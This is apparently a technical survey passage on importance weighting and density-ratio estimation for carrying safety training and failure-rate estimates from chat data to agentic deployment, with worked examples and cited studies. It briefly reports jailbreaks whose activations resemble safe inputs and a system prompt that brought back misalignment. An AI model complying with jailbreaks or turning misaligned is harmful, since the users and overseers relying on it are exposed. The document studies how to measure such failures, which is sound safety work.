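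Reweighting can't correct for deployment inputs that the training distribution doesn't cover, but safety training may still transfer to them. Li and colleagues, for example, made an agent behave well by training it on chats alone. Whether training transfers this way depends on how the model generalises, which we can't determine by reweighting the chats.

### When weighting changes the best model

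Shimodaira showed that equal weights are best when the model class can represent the truth. Otherwise, the density ratio is the best weight when there is plenty of data, and a weighting between the two is best when there is a moderate amount.

Suppose asking for confirmation is the right response in 10 percent of chats and 90 percent of agentic tasks, and a model can learn only one probability for both settings. Under log loss it learns the average, $0.95\times10\%+0.05\times90\%=14\%$ without weights and $0.40\times10\%+0.60\times90\%=58\%$ with them. The weighted model is a better compromise for deployment but is still wrong in both settings. A model with a separate probability for each setting learns 10 and 90 percent whether or not the developer uses weights.

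*Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024) gives a short proof of the general result. For each input, a model's expected log loss equals the true model's plus a KL divergence, which is never negative. The true model therefore has the lowest expected loss on every input, and so the lowest average loss under any distribution of inputs.

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation Is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, extended this to finite samples. When the model class contains the truth, no method beats unweighted maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor in the worst case. The excess loss in deployment is of the order of

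$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(I_q I_p^{-1})}{n},$$

where the Fisher information matrices $I_p$ and $I_q$ measure how precisely training and deployment inputs would determine the model's parameters. For the model with two separate probabilities, the trace is the sum of the two weights, $0.42+12$, whereas it would be $1+1$ if the distributions matched. Even the best method therefore has about six times the excess loss it would have if it trained on the same number of deployment examples.

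This result doesn't require a bounded density ratio, so it can apply where weighting is impossible. Suppose asking for confirmation is right 90 percent of the time in both chats and agentic tasks, and the model has a single parameter for the probability of asking in either setting. Training on chats alone then produces the right behaviour on agentic tasks. The behaviour transfers because the two settings share a parameter, as it does when two inputs have high pathway overlap. If agentic tasks had a separate parameter, the model would learn nothing about them from training on chats.

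Ge and colleagues argue that large models can represent almost any true distribution, which would make weights unnecessary. But safety fine-tuning may not fit their assumptions. Their main theorem assumes the loss has a unique minimum, but if all the data is chat, the rules "refuse harmful requests" and "refuse harmful requests in short chats" can fit the data equally well. Low-rank adapters and the penalty for moving away from the starting model also limit what fine-tuning can learn, so weights could still matter. We need experiments to find out whether they do in large networks.

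### A bound that doesn't need weights

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that requires neither full support nor identical right answers. It treats the model as a classifier $h$ from some class $\mathcal{H}$, for example one that decides whether to refuse or comply:

$$\varepsilon_q(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon_p(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(p,q)+\lambda.$$

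- $\varepsilon_q(h)$ and $\varepsilon_p(h)$ are the classifier's error rates in deployment and training.
- $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ measures how different the inputs look to classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$. For any two of these classifiers, one can compare how often they disagree in training and in deployment. The term is twice the largest difference over all such pairs.
- $\lambda$ is the lowest total error, training plus deployment, that any single classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ achieves. It is large if the two settings call for conflicting behaviour.

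The proof compares $h$ with the classifier $h^*$ that achieves $\lambda$. In deployment, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most $\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ higher in deployment than in training. In training, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these limits gives the bound.

Developers can estimate the distance term from unlabelled inputs, but this adds an error term that grows with the complexity of $\mathcal{H}$ and would be enormous if $\mathcal{H}$ contained every classifier a language model could represent. They can't calculate $\lambda$ without knowing the right responses to deployment inputs.

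The chat example shows how loose the bound can be. Two classifiers that agree on all chats and disagree on all agentic tasks differ on 5 percent of training inputs and 60 percent of deployment inputs, which makes the distance term 55 percent. The bound is then $1.95+55$, or about 57 percent, even if $\lambda$ is zero. The true rate is 12.4 percent, and weighting recovers it. With no agentic examples in training, the bound rises only to 61 percent, although weighting no longer works. Johansson and colleagues criticise bounds of this type for penalising any difference between the distributions, even where the training data covers every deployment input.

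### Weights computed on internal states

Instead of comparing texts, a developer could compare what the model computes from them. Let $z=\phi(x)$ be an internal state, such as an activation vector or the shares of tokens that each expert processes, and use $q(z)/p(z)$ as the weight. The weighted training loss is then

$$\mathbb{E}_p\!\left[\frac{q(z)}{p(z)}\,\ell\right]=\sum_z q(z)\,\mathbb{E}_p[\ell\mid z],
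\qquad\text{while}\qquad
R_q=\sum_z q(z)\,\mathbb{E}_q[\ell\mid z].$$

Reweighting training examples by their internal state $z = \phi(x)$ is sure to recover the deployment loss only if the expected loss given each state is the same in training and deployment. Overlap between training and deployment is easier to achieve for states than for texts, but the condition on the loss is stronger, because many texts can share one state. Johansson and colleagues show that covariate shift can hold for the inputs and still fail for $z$, because the average loss at a given $z$ depends on the mix of inputs that produce it, and that mix can change. For arbitrary distributions, the condition on the loss is guaranteed only if $\phi$ is invertible, meaning that no two inputs produce the same state.

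Suppose the model in the ledger example uses its experts in the same proportions for transfers between one client's own accounts and transfers between two different clients. It fails on 1 percent of the same-client transfers and 40 percent of the different-client transfers. Different-client transfers make up 10 percent of the inputs with this routing pattern in training, but 50 percent in deployment. If the pattern is equally common in training and deployment, every input with it gets a weight of 1. The weighted estimate of the failure rate on these inputs is then 4.9 percent, but the true rate in deployment is 20.5 percent.

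Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, derive an exact formula for errors of this kind, known as omitted-variable bias. Let $g$ be the expected loss and $w$ the weight when both use the full input, and let $g_z$ and $w_z$ be their counterparts when only the internal state is available. Then

$$R_q-\mathbb{E}_p[w_z\,\ell]=\mathbb{E}_p\big[(g-g_z)(w-w_z)\big].$$

In the ledger example, the full weights are 5 for transfers between different clients and 0.56 for the rest. The formula gives $0.1\times0.351\times4+0.9\times(-0.039)\times(-0.44)\approx0.156$, which is the gap between 4.9 and 20.5 percent. The bias is zero if the omitted information affects only the loss or only the weights. An internal state can therefore omit many details without causing bias, such as the client's industry if the model fails equally often in every industry.

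Internal states can also have the same distribution in training and deployment when the inputs don't overlap at all. In an example from Johansson and colleagues, inputs are points in a square, and the right label depends only on whether the point is in the upper or lower half. Training points are all in the upper left and lower right quarters, and deployment points are all in the other two. A representation that keeps only the horizontal coordinate has the same distribution in both settings, so every weight is 1. A classifier that uses this coordinate to fit the training data perfectly is always wrong in deployment. In the Ben-David bound, the distance term is zero but $\lambda$ is 1. Johansson and colleagues prove that moving from inputs to a representation never increases the distance term or decreases $\lambda$.

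Safety failures may be especially prone to this problem. Jain and colleagues found that jailbreaks produced activations like those of safe inputs. If a jailbreak and a harmless request have nearly the same $z$, the training data at that $z$ consists mostly of harmless requests that the model rightly answered. Reweighting that data would then count the jailbreaks as harmless requests too. The model complies because its activations don't distinguish the jailbreak from a harmless request, and the weights don't reflect the change for the same reason.

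### Omitted variables in language models

Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, apply this theory to text. Their estimators use only a numerical representation of each text, so they can miss both information that the representation loses and information that was never in the text, such as who wrote it. The size of the bias is at most

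$$\rho\,C_Y\,C_D\,\sigma\,\nu.$$

- $\sigma^2$ is the mean squared error when the representation is used to predict the loss.
- $\nu^2=\mathbb{E}_p[w_z^2]$ is the inverse of the effective sample fraction.
- $C_Y^2$ is the share of the remaining variation in the loss that the omitted variables explain.
- $C_D^2$ is the proportional increase in the mean squared weight when the weights take the omitted variables into account.
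- $\rho$ measures how closely the errors in the loss and the weights are related.

Developers can estimate $\sigma$ and $\nu$ from the data, but the other three depend on what the representation leaves out. Lin and colleagues suggest getting plausible values for these three by hiding some known features and measuring how much difference that makes.

They tested the approach by evaluating GPT-4.1 on competition maths. The source distribution was MATH, whose problems GPT-4.1 had probably seen in training. One target distribution had superficial changes, such as new numbers, and the other had changes to the logic of the problems. They adjusted for the shift with an estimator that combines weights with predictions of the loss and stays valid if either part is correct. The adjusted estimates were still too optimistic on both targets, and more so when the logic had changed. Word-count features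 and older language models missed most of the change in logic. For nearly all of them, $\nu^2$ was close to 1, which suggests almost perfect overlap. Representations from GPT-4.1 gave a much larger value and were the least affected by omitted variables.

A high effective sample size can be a bad sign, because the weights are also nearly equal when the representation can't detect the shift. The experiment concerned maths rather than safety, but recognising that a familiar-looking problem has different logic is similar to recognising that a routine-looking transfer is theft.

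Lin and colleagues also trained small models to minimise the worst loss that the bound allows. On ratings of emotion in sentences and on hate speech detection, this approach did better than standard adjustment when they assumed moderate omitted-variable bias, but performance fell when they assumed too much bias.

### How much an internal state leaves out

In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that in standard transformers with smooth activation functions and random initial weights, different prompts almost surely produce different final states at the last token, both before and after training. They also found no two prompts with the same state in billions of comparisons on six models. The proof seems to contradict Lin and colleagues, who consider some loss of information almost inevitable when a model turns text into numbers.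 Expert choices recorded for each token also preserve most of the text. In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) trained a decoder that recovered 91.2 percent of the tokens in 32-token passages from these choices alone.

These results apply to complete records, but in practice the weights usually come from summaries. Averaging expert choices over a ledger discards their order, which may be all that distinguishes a payment from A to B from a payment from B to A. A simple classifier used to estimate the weights can also miss a very small difference in the full state.

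The original problem remains when using the full state. If $\phi$ is invertible, $q(z)/p(z)$ equals $q(x)/p(x)$, so a developer would get the same weights as from the texts, with the same lack of support. Even a perfect record of the state can't include information that was never in the text. A useful summary has to merge many texts while keeping apart those on which the model fails at different rates, so choosing one requires knowing what the failures depend on.

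### Internal states change during training

Training also changes the function $\phi$. *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Deep Learning under Distribution Shift* (Fang, Lu et al., 2020) describes a circular problem in which estimating good weights requires features from a trained network, but training that network properly requires the weights. If the network is first trained without weights, its features are biased towards the training distribution. The proposed method alternates between the two steps, estimating new weights from the current features in every mini-batch.

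Safety fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model that already has useful features, so a developer could compute all the importance weights from that model's internal states and keep them fixed. The density ratio for those frozen states stays correct, but the condition on the loss may stop holding because $\ell$ changes as the model trains. For example, the model might come to fail mainly on forty-step tasks, while the frozen states don't encode the number of steps.

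In mixture-of-experts models, routing can change even when the text stays the same. *Router Drift Control* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies reinforcement learning systems in which one program generates responses and another trains on them. The same response can go to different experts in the two programs, because the model was updated between generation and training or because the programs round numbers differently. The paper measures this drift in each layer as half the sum of the absolute differences in each expert's share of the selections, then averages over layers. If a layer's shares change from 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent to 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent, its drift is 0.1.

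Jin and colleagues point out that token probabilities can't fully reveal such changes, because switching between two experts with identical outputs leaves the probabilities the same but trains different weights. When they discarded the 8 percent of responses with the most drift, average peak accuracy on two maths competitions was 5.5 points higher than when they corrected for token probabilities alone. Routing may be more stable in other kinds of training, such as OLMoE's supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

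For agents, training can also change the deployment distribution $q$. A model that learns to stop and ask at step ten of the ledger task will produce different contexts from then on. Importance weights based on logs of the old model's behaviour would be wrong for the new one, even if the internal states kept their meaning.

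## Estimating density ratios from a model's activations

Developers have two samples, the safety data from $p$ and a log of deployment inputs from $q$, but they know neither density. They could estimate both densities and divide, but a small error in a density close to zero becomes a large error in the ratio. The usual methods therefore estimate the density ratio directly. They work on any vector $z$, including a hidden activation or a list of expert shares.

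### The classifier method

Suppose a developer pools $n_p$ training examples with $n_q$ deployment examples and trains a classifier to tell them apart. Let $c(z)$ be the probability that an example with vector $z$ came from deployment. By Bayes' rule,

$$c(z)=\frac{n_q\,q(z)}{n_q\,q(z)+n_p\,p(z)},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{c(z)}{1-c(z)}=\frac{n_q\,q(z)}{n_p\,p(z)}.$$

Multiplying the odds by $n_p/n_q$ corrects for the sample sizes and gives the density ratio:

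$$w(z)=\frac{q(z)}{p(z)}=\frac{n_p}{n_q}\cdot\frac{c(z)}{1-c(z)}.$$

In the earlier example with chat and agentic tasks, pooling 10,000 training and 1,000 deployment examples gives 500 agentic examples from training and 600 from deployment. The odds that an agentic example comes from deployment are 600 to 500, or 1.2. Multiplying by 10, the ratio of training to deployment examples, gives the same weight of 12 as before. For chat, the odds are 400 to 9,500, and multiplying by 10 gives a weight of 0.42.

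### Fitting the ratio directly

Kernel mean matching looks for one weight $w_i$ per training example, so that the weighted training data has the same average features as the deployment data:

$$\min_{w}\;\Big\|\frac{1}{n_p}\sum_i w_i\,\psi(z_i)-\frac{1}{n_q}\sum_j\psi(z'_j)\Big\|^2,$$

where $z_i$ are training examples and $z'_j$ deployment examples. The weights must lie between 0 and some limit $B$ and average about 1. Kimura and Hino point out that matching a finite number of averages doesn't determine the ratio. The method therefore uses a feature map $\psi$ with infinitely many features, which it never has to compute because the objective depends only on a kernel, a measure of similarity between pairs of examples.

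The Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP) fits a function $\hat w$ so that $\hat w\,p$ is as close as possible to $q$ in KL divergence. Only one term of that divergence depends on $\hat w$, so the problem becomes

$$\max_{\hat w}\;\frac{1}{n_q}\sum_j\log\hat w(z'_j)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac{1}{n_p}\sum_i\hat w(z_i)=1.$$

Least-squares importance fitting minimises the squared error $\tfrac12\mathbb{E}_p[(\hat w-w)^2]$. This seems to require the true ratio, but $\mathbb{E}_p[w\,\hat w]=\mathbb{E}_q[\hat w]$ by the reweighting identity, and the term $\tfrac12\mathbb{E}_p[w^2]$ doesn't depend on $\hat w$. What remains is

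$$\min_{\hat w}\;\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_p[\hat w^2]-\mathbb{E}_q[\hat w],$$

which a developer can estimate from the two samples. For agentic tasks, with 5 percent of training and 60 percent of deployment, the objective is $0.025\,\hat w^2-0.6\,\hat w$, which is lowest at $\hat w=12$.

With just two groups of inputs, all these methods give the same answer. With many features, the result depends on which functions a method can fit. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (Enabe and Provasi, 2026) compared several methods on bank marketing data with 46 features and census data with 147. At default settings, KLIEP and a version of least-squares fitting gave nearly constant weights, with an effective sample size of about 97 percent of the data on every shift. A logistic regression classifier gave between 9 and 28 percent. Choosing a method by effective sample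 size alone would have favored the first two, even though they had learned almost nothing. Enabe and Provasi didn't tune those two methods, and tuning might have improved them.

### Limiting the largest weights

A relative ratio replaces the training density in the denominator with a mixture of the two densities:

$$w_\lambda(z)=\frac{q(z)}{(1-\lambda)\,p(z)+\lambda\,q(z)}.$$

It can never exceed $1/\lambda$. Clipping, a simpler method, replaces every weight above a threshold with the threshold. Both methods reduce variance but bias the result towards the training distribution. The table applies them to the earlier example, where the true failure rate in deployment is 12.4 percent. The last two columns use weights rescaled to average 1.

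| Weights | Chat | Agentic | Effective sample size | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact ratio | 0.42 | 12 | 14% | 12.4% |
| Relative ratio, $\lambda=0.1$ | 0.45 | 5.7 | 28% | 8.6% |
| Clipped at 5 | 0.42 | 5 | 30% | 8.3% |

Limiting the weights doubles the effective sample size here but underestimates the failure rate by about a third. The right limit is also hard to choose. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much existing work assumes the ratio either has an upper limit or is known exactly.

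When the goal is to estimate a failure rate, predictions of the loss can remove some of the bias. Shi, Liu and Zhou (2026), in *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift*, use this approach to estimate how well a classifier will perform on new data without reliable labels. Let $m(z)$ be the true failure rate at $z$ and $\hat m(z)$ a prediction of it. The estimate averages the predictions over deployment inputs and adds the weighted prediction errors from training:

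$$\mathbb{E}_q[\hat m]+\mathbb{E}_p\big[\hat w\,(\ell-\hat m)\big].$$

If the failure rate at each $z$ is the same in training and deployment, the error of this estimate is $\mathbb{E}_p[(w-\hat w)(\hat m-m)]$, the average product of the errors in the weights and the predictions. Suppose the estimated agentic weight is 9 instead of 12 and the predicted agentic failure rate is 15 percent instead of 20. The weights alone, without rescaling, give a deployment failure rate of 9.4 percent, and so do the predictions alone. Combining them gives 11.65 percent, which is closer to the true rate of 12.4 percent.

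### Weights from a network's own hidden layers

In 2020, Fang and colleagues first proposed computing importance weights from the network being trained. In each mini-batch, their method passes training examples and examples from the deployment distribution through the current network. It then computes the weights by applying kernel mean matching to either the outputs of a hidden layer or the loss values, and takes a training step with the weighted loss.

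The loss version only needs weights that make the current model's average training loss match its average deployment loss, which is less demanding than estimating the true ratio. It reduces each example to a single number, which avoids the difficulty of comparing long vectors. But calculating the deployment loss requires the right responses to some deployment inputs.

Fang and colleagues tested the method on images with wrong labels and changed class proportions, but not on covariate shift. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, they corrupted 40 percent of the training labels and provided 1,000 correctly labelled images for comparison. Kernel mean matching on the raw images gave 44 percent accuracy. Matching hidden outputs from a network trained without importance weights and then frozen gave 66 percent, and updating the network and the importance weights together gave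 79 percent. The best version that used losses instead of hidden outputs reached 80 percent. When class proportions changed on a clothing dataset, the average error in the importance weights was 0.45, compared with 1.10 for matching raw images.

For safety data, the loss version could hide the fact that the training data lacks some kinds of deployment input. Suppose the training data is all chat and the model fails on 1 percent of it, but it fails on 12.4 percent of deployment inputs because they include agentic tasks. Giving failed chats a weight of 12.4 and the others 0.88 makes the average losses match. The model then trains harder on the chats it gets wrong, and the matching averages don't reveal that agentic examples are missing.

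### A procedure for activations and expert counts

The closest published examples use text embeddings, which are vectors that a separate model produces to represent a text's meaning. *Fisher Random Walk* (2025) reduced embeddings of exam questions to six principal components, the directions in which they vary most, then fitted a relative density ratio by least squares. It used the ratio to reweight questions on clinical knowledge to resemble questions on college medicine. Comparisons of language models on the reweighted questions closely matched those on actual college medicine questions, so the method seems to work at least for these two closely related subjects.

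A developer could apply it to a model's internal states as follows:

1. Collect a random sample of deployment contexts, each ending where the model is about to respond or act. They need no labels. Successive steps of one agentic task have nearly identical contexts, so all steps of a task should go in the same part of the data when the developer splits it for testing.
2. Run both samples through the same frozen copy of the model, with the same software. Otherwise, rounding differences could change the routing, and a classifier might learn to recognise the software.
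3. Choose a layer and a token position. The last token before the response can carry information from the whole context. Among layers, a sensible choice is one whose activations best predict the model's failures on labelled examples, because the weights must reflect differences that affect failure. For expert counts, use each expert's share of the selections in every layer.
4. Reduce the vector to a manageable number of dimensions and fit the classifier. Shi and colleagues use cross-fitting, in which each example gets its weight from a classifier trained on the other parts of the data. This keeps the classifier from memorising the examples it must weight.
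5. Check calibration on held-out examples. Of those to which the classifier gives a probability of 0.8, about 80 percent should come from deployment.
6. Convert the probabilities into weights and compute the effective sample size. Then check whether the weighted training data matches deployment in ways that the classifier didn't use directly, such as the share of contexts with tools, their length and their language.

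Reducing the dimensions can discard the most important information. The largest principal components of a hidden state may represent subject and format, while a small component may represent the difference between a permitted transfer and a forbidden one.

Expert counts from short texts are noisy. Suppose a layer has 64 experts, with eight active per token. If the router chose experts at random, a ten-token chat message would leave about 17 of them unused, while a long ledger would leave almost none unused. A classifier could then separate the two texts by counting unused experts, even though the router treated them alike. Sampling the same number of tokens from every text would remove this difference.

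### When the classifier is almost certain

If the training and deployment samples are equally large, a classifier probability of 0.99 that an example comes from deployment means a weight of 99, and 0.999 means a weight of 999. A difference of less than one percentage point in the probability therefore changes the weight by a factor of about ten. It takes many held-out examples to tell which probability is right, because about ten in 1,000 come from training if the true probability is 0.99, and about one if it is 0.999. Those few training examples get the largest weights.

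High-dimensional activations make such extreme probabilities likely. Enabe and Provasi use a simple case in which $z$ is a single number, normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and deployment moves its mean from 0 to $\mu$. Then

$$w(z)=e^{\mu z-\mu^2/2},\qquad \mathbb{E}_p[w^2]=e^{\mu^2},$$

so the effective sample size is a fraction $e^{-\mu^2}$ of the data. With a shift of 0.1, that is 99 percent. If 1,000 independent coordinates each shift by 0.1, the exponents add up and the fraction is $e^{-10}$, or about 0.005 percent. The coordinates of a real hidden state are not independent, but a model like Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 of them.

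Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, met this problem with prompt embeddings of 384 to 1,024 dimensions. They wanted sets of answers that contained the correct one with a chosen probability. Under a large shift, a new prompt's weight could be far greater than those of the labelled examples, and the set would then include every possible answer. So they replaced the new prompt's weight with the largest weight among the labelled examples. On a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, their sets contained the correct answer more reliably than those from the standard method.

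If the classifier separates the samples perfectly, every training example gets odds near zero. Rescaling the weights to average 1 then magnifies tiny differences between those odds, so noise may give a few examples most of the total weight.

A classifier may separate the two kinds of input perfectly by using details that don't affect safety. Deployment contexts may all contain one company's system prompt, a timestamp or a particular way of listing tools, and activations represent these details too. To check, a developer could put the safety examples into the deployment format and fit the classifier again. If it can no longer separate the samples, the difference was formatting. The developer could then use the reformatted examples to estimate the weights, provided the model fails equally often in both formats. The developer would need to test this too, because Dubiński and colleagues found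 that a coding-style system prompt could bring back misalignment.

If the difference remains, splitting the problem into easier parts may help. Telescoping estimation, which Kimura and Hino describe, builds a chain of intermediate datasets between the two samples and multiplies the ratios between neighbouring datasets. A ratio of 999 could be the product of three ratios of about 10, each corresponding to a classifier probability of only 0.91. But the errors in these ratios also multiply, and the intermediate activations might not correspond to any real text.

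### Constrained ratio networks

Enabe and Provasi train a neural network to output the ratio by least-squares fitting, while requiring it to satisfy equations that hold for the true ratio:

$$\mathbb{E}_p[\hat w]=1,\qquad \mathbb{E}_p[\hat w\,\phi_j]=\mathbb{E}_q[\phi_j].$$

Each $\phi_j$ is a chosen property of the input, such as age in census data or the presence of tools for a language model. Training adds a penalty for violating each equation and steadily strengthens the correction while the violation persists.

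They first tried the method on the shifted normal distribution, where the true ratio is known. With a shift of 0.5, an unconstrained network matched the averages of $z$ and $z^2$ almost exactly, but its error at individual points was 0.127, well above their target of 0.05. The constraints reduced this error to 0.080. Matching averages, as in the last step of the procedure above, is therefore a necessary but insufficient check.

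With larger shifts, the network underestimated the highest weights, which made the data look more informative than it was. At a shift of 2, the estimated effective sample size was 4.3 percent of the data, while the true value was 1.8 percent. Overconfident classifiers make the opposite error and produce weights that are too extreme.

On six real shifts, Enabe and Provasi also calculated an upper limit on the deployment error, which should hold at least 95 percent of the time under the method's assumptions. It held in every run for the three shifts where the proportions of the two labels were stable. In the other three, where the proportions changed by 6, 14 and 42 percentage points, it held in 40, 30 and 0 percent of runs. They conclude that the right label for a given input had changed, which violates the covariate shift assumption. This is plausible, but label proportions can also change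 under pure covariate shift. They also clipped the weights at 5, which could have made the limit too low. Either way, the effective sample size and the matched averages are calculated from inputs alone, so they can't reveal a change in the right responses.

### Weights for long agentic tasks

A whole agentic task is a sequence of contexts and actions, or a trajectory. Its density ratio is the ratio for the starting context times a ratio for every later step:

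$$w(x_{0:T})=\frac{q(x_0)}{p(x_0)}\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{q(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{p(x_t\mid x_{<t})}.$$

In a survey of such ratios, Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, distinguish three levels of weak support:

- Non-coverage: deployment can produce trajectories that training can't, for example because the agent has a new tool. The ratio doesn't exist for these.
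- Thin overlap: training covers everything that deployment can produce, but some of it so rarely that the ratio has no upper limit.
- Singularity: the two distributions have no trajectories in common, even if their individual steps look alike. For example, each training ledger might concern one client and each deployment ledger two. Any single line could come from either, but no complete ledger could.

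Chen and colleagues warn against mistaking non-coverage for thin overlap. Clipping stabilizes the estimates in both cases, but it can't supply information about trajectories that never occurred in training. The output of a fitted ratio function doesn't reveal non-coverage, because the function returns a value for any input, including those far from all training examples.

They also state that a single step missing from the training data makes the two trajectory distributions singular, but their argument shows only that the ratio doesn't exist for trajectories containing that step. If 30 percent of deployed tasks use the new tool, the developer can still estimate the failure rate on the other 70 percent, which limits the overall rate to a range 30 percentage points wide.

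Even with full coverage, long tasks quickly use up the data. If the ratios $r_t$ at successive steps are independent and have the same distribution, the second moment of the trajectory ratio is

$$\mathbb{E}_p[w^2]=\big(\mathbb{E}_p[r_1^2]\big)^T.$$

Suppose the model chooses between two actions at each step, equally often in training but about 66 and 34 percent of the time in deployment. The second moment of the density ratio for one step is then about 1.1, so a single step keeps 91 percent of the effective sample size. If the steps are independent, the second moment over fifty steps is $1.1^{50}\approx117$, and 10,000 trajectories have an effective sample size of about 85. Over a hundred steps, the second moment is nearly 14,000, and the effective sample size falls below one. The steps of a real task depend on one another, so the second moment may grow faster or slower.

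This calculation uses the exact ratios. If a developer overestimates every one-step ratio by 2 percent, the product over fifty steps is 2.7 times the true value.

The exponential growth comes from weighting whole trajectories. A developer can instead weight each step separately, by how much more often similar internal states occur in deployment than in training. Chen and colleagues describe a version of this for processes that settle into a stable long-run pattern. The weights no longer multiply over time, but they can only correct averages over steps, which don't show how failures are spread across tasks. For example, a model that fails at 1 percent of steps in forty-step tasks could be failing at every step of one task in a hundred, or at one step in each of forty tasks in a hundred.

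## Whether reweighting changes what a large network learns

Suppose a developer knows the exact density ratio for each training example and multiplies that example's loss by it. A network large enough to fit every example can bring all the losses close to zero at once, whatever the ratios are. Fitting one example then doesn't require fitting another less well, so the reweighting may make little difference to the finished network.

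### Importance weights over long training

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2019) tested whether weighting one class of examples more heavily than another changes what a network learns. They trained a convolutional network, a standard design for images, to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, using 5,000 images of each and 17 weightings from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the share of test images that the network called dogs followed the weights. After 1,000 epochs, that share had no clear relationship to the weights. On average, 82 percent of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on a test image, compared with 78 percent of models that differed only in their random seeds. The 82 percent figure uses majority votes over nine seeds, which removes some noise, but the weights evidently mattered little by then.

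Flipping 5 percent of the training labels didn't stop the effect of the weights from fading, because the network could fit the wrong labels too. The researchers also fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The effect faded here as well, but with extreme weights it took more than 100 epochs to settle, whereas people typically fine-tune BERT for three or four.

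L2 regularization, a penalty on the squared size of the network's parameters, preserved some of the effect of weighting the loss, but dropout, which randomly switches off hidden units during training, did not. In a residual network, the loss weights still had an effect after 1,000 epochs, but only if the network used batch normalization, which rescales activations within each batch. Byrd and Lipton couldn't explain why. Leaving part of one class out of the training data changed the predictions, and weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance.

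*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo, 2025) repeated much of this on a smaller scale. By about epoch 230, the cat and dog classifiers trained with weights from 128:1 to 1:128 had converged to labeling half of the test images as dogs. L2 regularization again preserved some of the weights' effect and dropout didn't, but L2 made no difference when the training classes were unequal in size. Weighting did improve a small neural network on a simple two-dimensional dataset with unequal classes.

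Both studies mostly weighted examples by their correct label, whereas density ratios under covariate shift depend on the input. Vo therefore added a test in which cats and dogs were both labelled "animals", cars and trucks were both labelled "vehicles", and the mix within each group changed between training and testing. Accuracy was about 50.3 percent with weights, without weights and even without any shift. Because the method failed even without a shift, we can't tell from this test whether weights correct for one.

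### An example with two points

A case with only two training examples shows why the effect fades. Put a chat message at $x=-1$, where the model should go ahead, and an agentic step at $x=+1$, where it should stop and ask. The model computes $f(x)=ax+b$ and stops when $f$ is positive, so its decision boundary is at $x=-b/a$. The agentic example has ten times the weight, and the loss is exponential:

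$$L=e^{-(a-b)}+10\,e^{-(a+b)}.$$

The quantities $u=a-b$ and $v=a+b$ are the margins, which measure how far each output lies on the correct side of zero. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, they follow separate equations, because the gradients of $f$ at the two points are perpendicular:

$$\frac{du}{dt}=2e^{-u},\qquad \frac{dv}{dt}=20e^{-v}.$$

Starting from $a=b=0$, the solutions are $u=\ln(1+2t)$ and $v=\ln(1+20t)$, and the boundary is at

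$$-\frac ba=-\frac{v-u}{v+u}.$$

| Time | Weighted loss | Boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.3 | −0.80 |
| 1 | 0.81 | −0.47 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | −0.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | −0.07 |

With weights, the model at first stops on most inputs between the two examples, including many closer to the chat message. The boundary then drifts back towards 0, where it would have been throughout without weights.

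The reason is that a weight of 10 is equivalent to subtracting 2.3 from the margin, since $10e^{-v}=e^{-(v-\ln 10)}$. Training then makes the weighted margin larger than the other by up to 2.3. This difference is large when the margins are around 1 but negligible when they are around 100. However, the margins grow only logarithmically, so the boundary wouldn't reach −0.01 until a time of about $10^{49}$. The output exactly halfway between the points rises to 1.15 and stays there, although the range of inputs on which the two models disagree keeps shrinking.

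The early benefit of reweighting can be large when one group is rare. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network learned to tell the common digits apart by step 40 but the rare ones only by step 183. With weights, it was learning all the distinctions at a similar pace by step 70. In their simplified model, the time needed to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to its strength in the training data, and suitable weights make those strengths equal. Given enough time, both versions learn all the distinctions and reach the same outputs.

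### General results

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, prove that the two-point result holds for any linear classifier that can separate its training data. They assume that the weights lie between fixed positive limits and that the loss falls exponentially as the margin grows, as cross-entropy does. Gradient descent then converges in direction to the maximum-margin classifier, whose smallest margin is as large as possible for parameters of a given length. The distance from that classifier shrinks in proportion to $1/\log t$, where $t$ is the number of steps. The weights affect only the constant factor, which is smaller when the examples closest to the boundary have the most weight.

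Their result is weaker for neural networks. It applies only if multiplying all the parameters by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. This is true of networks of rectified linear units without bias terms, but not of transformers, because scaling the parameters of an attention head changes which tokens it attends to. If training with a very small L2 penalty reaches the lowest possible loss, the smallest margin approaches the same maximum however the training examples are weighted. But two networks with the same smallest margin could still respond differently to new inputs.

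Xu and colleagues show that example weights do have a lasting effect when a linear classifier can't separate all of its data. Some errors are unavoidable in that case, and the weights determine how the model trades off errors on some examples against errors on others.

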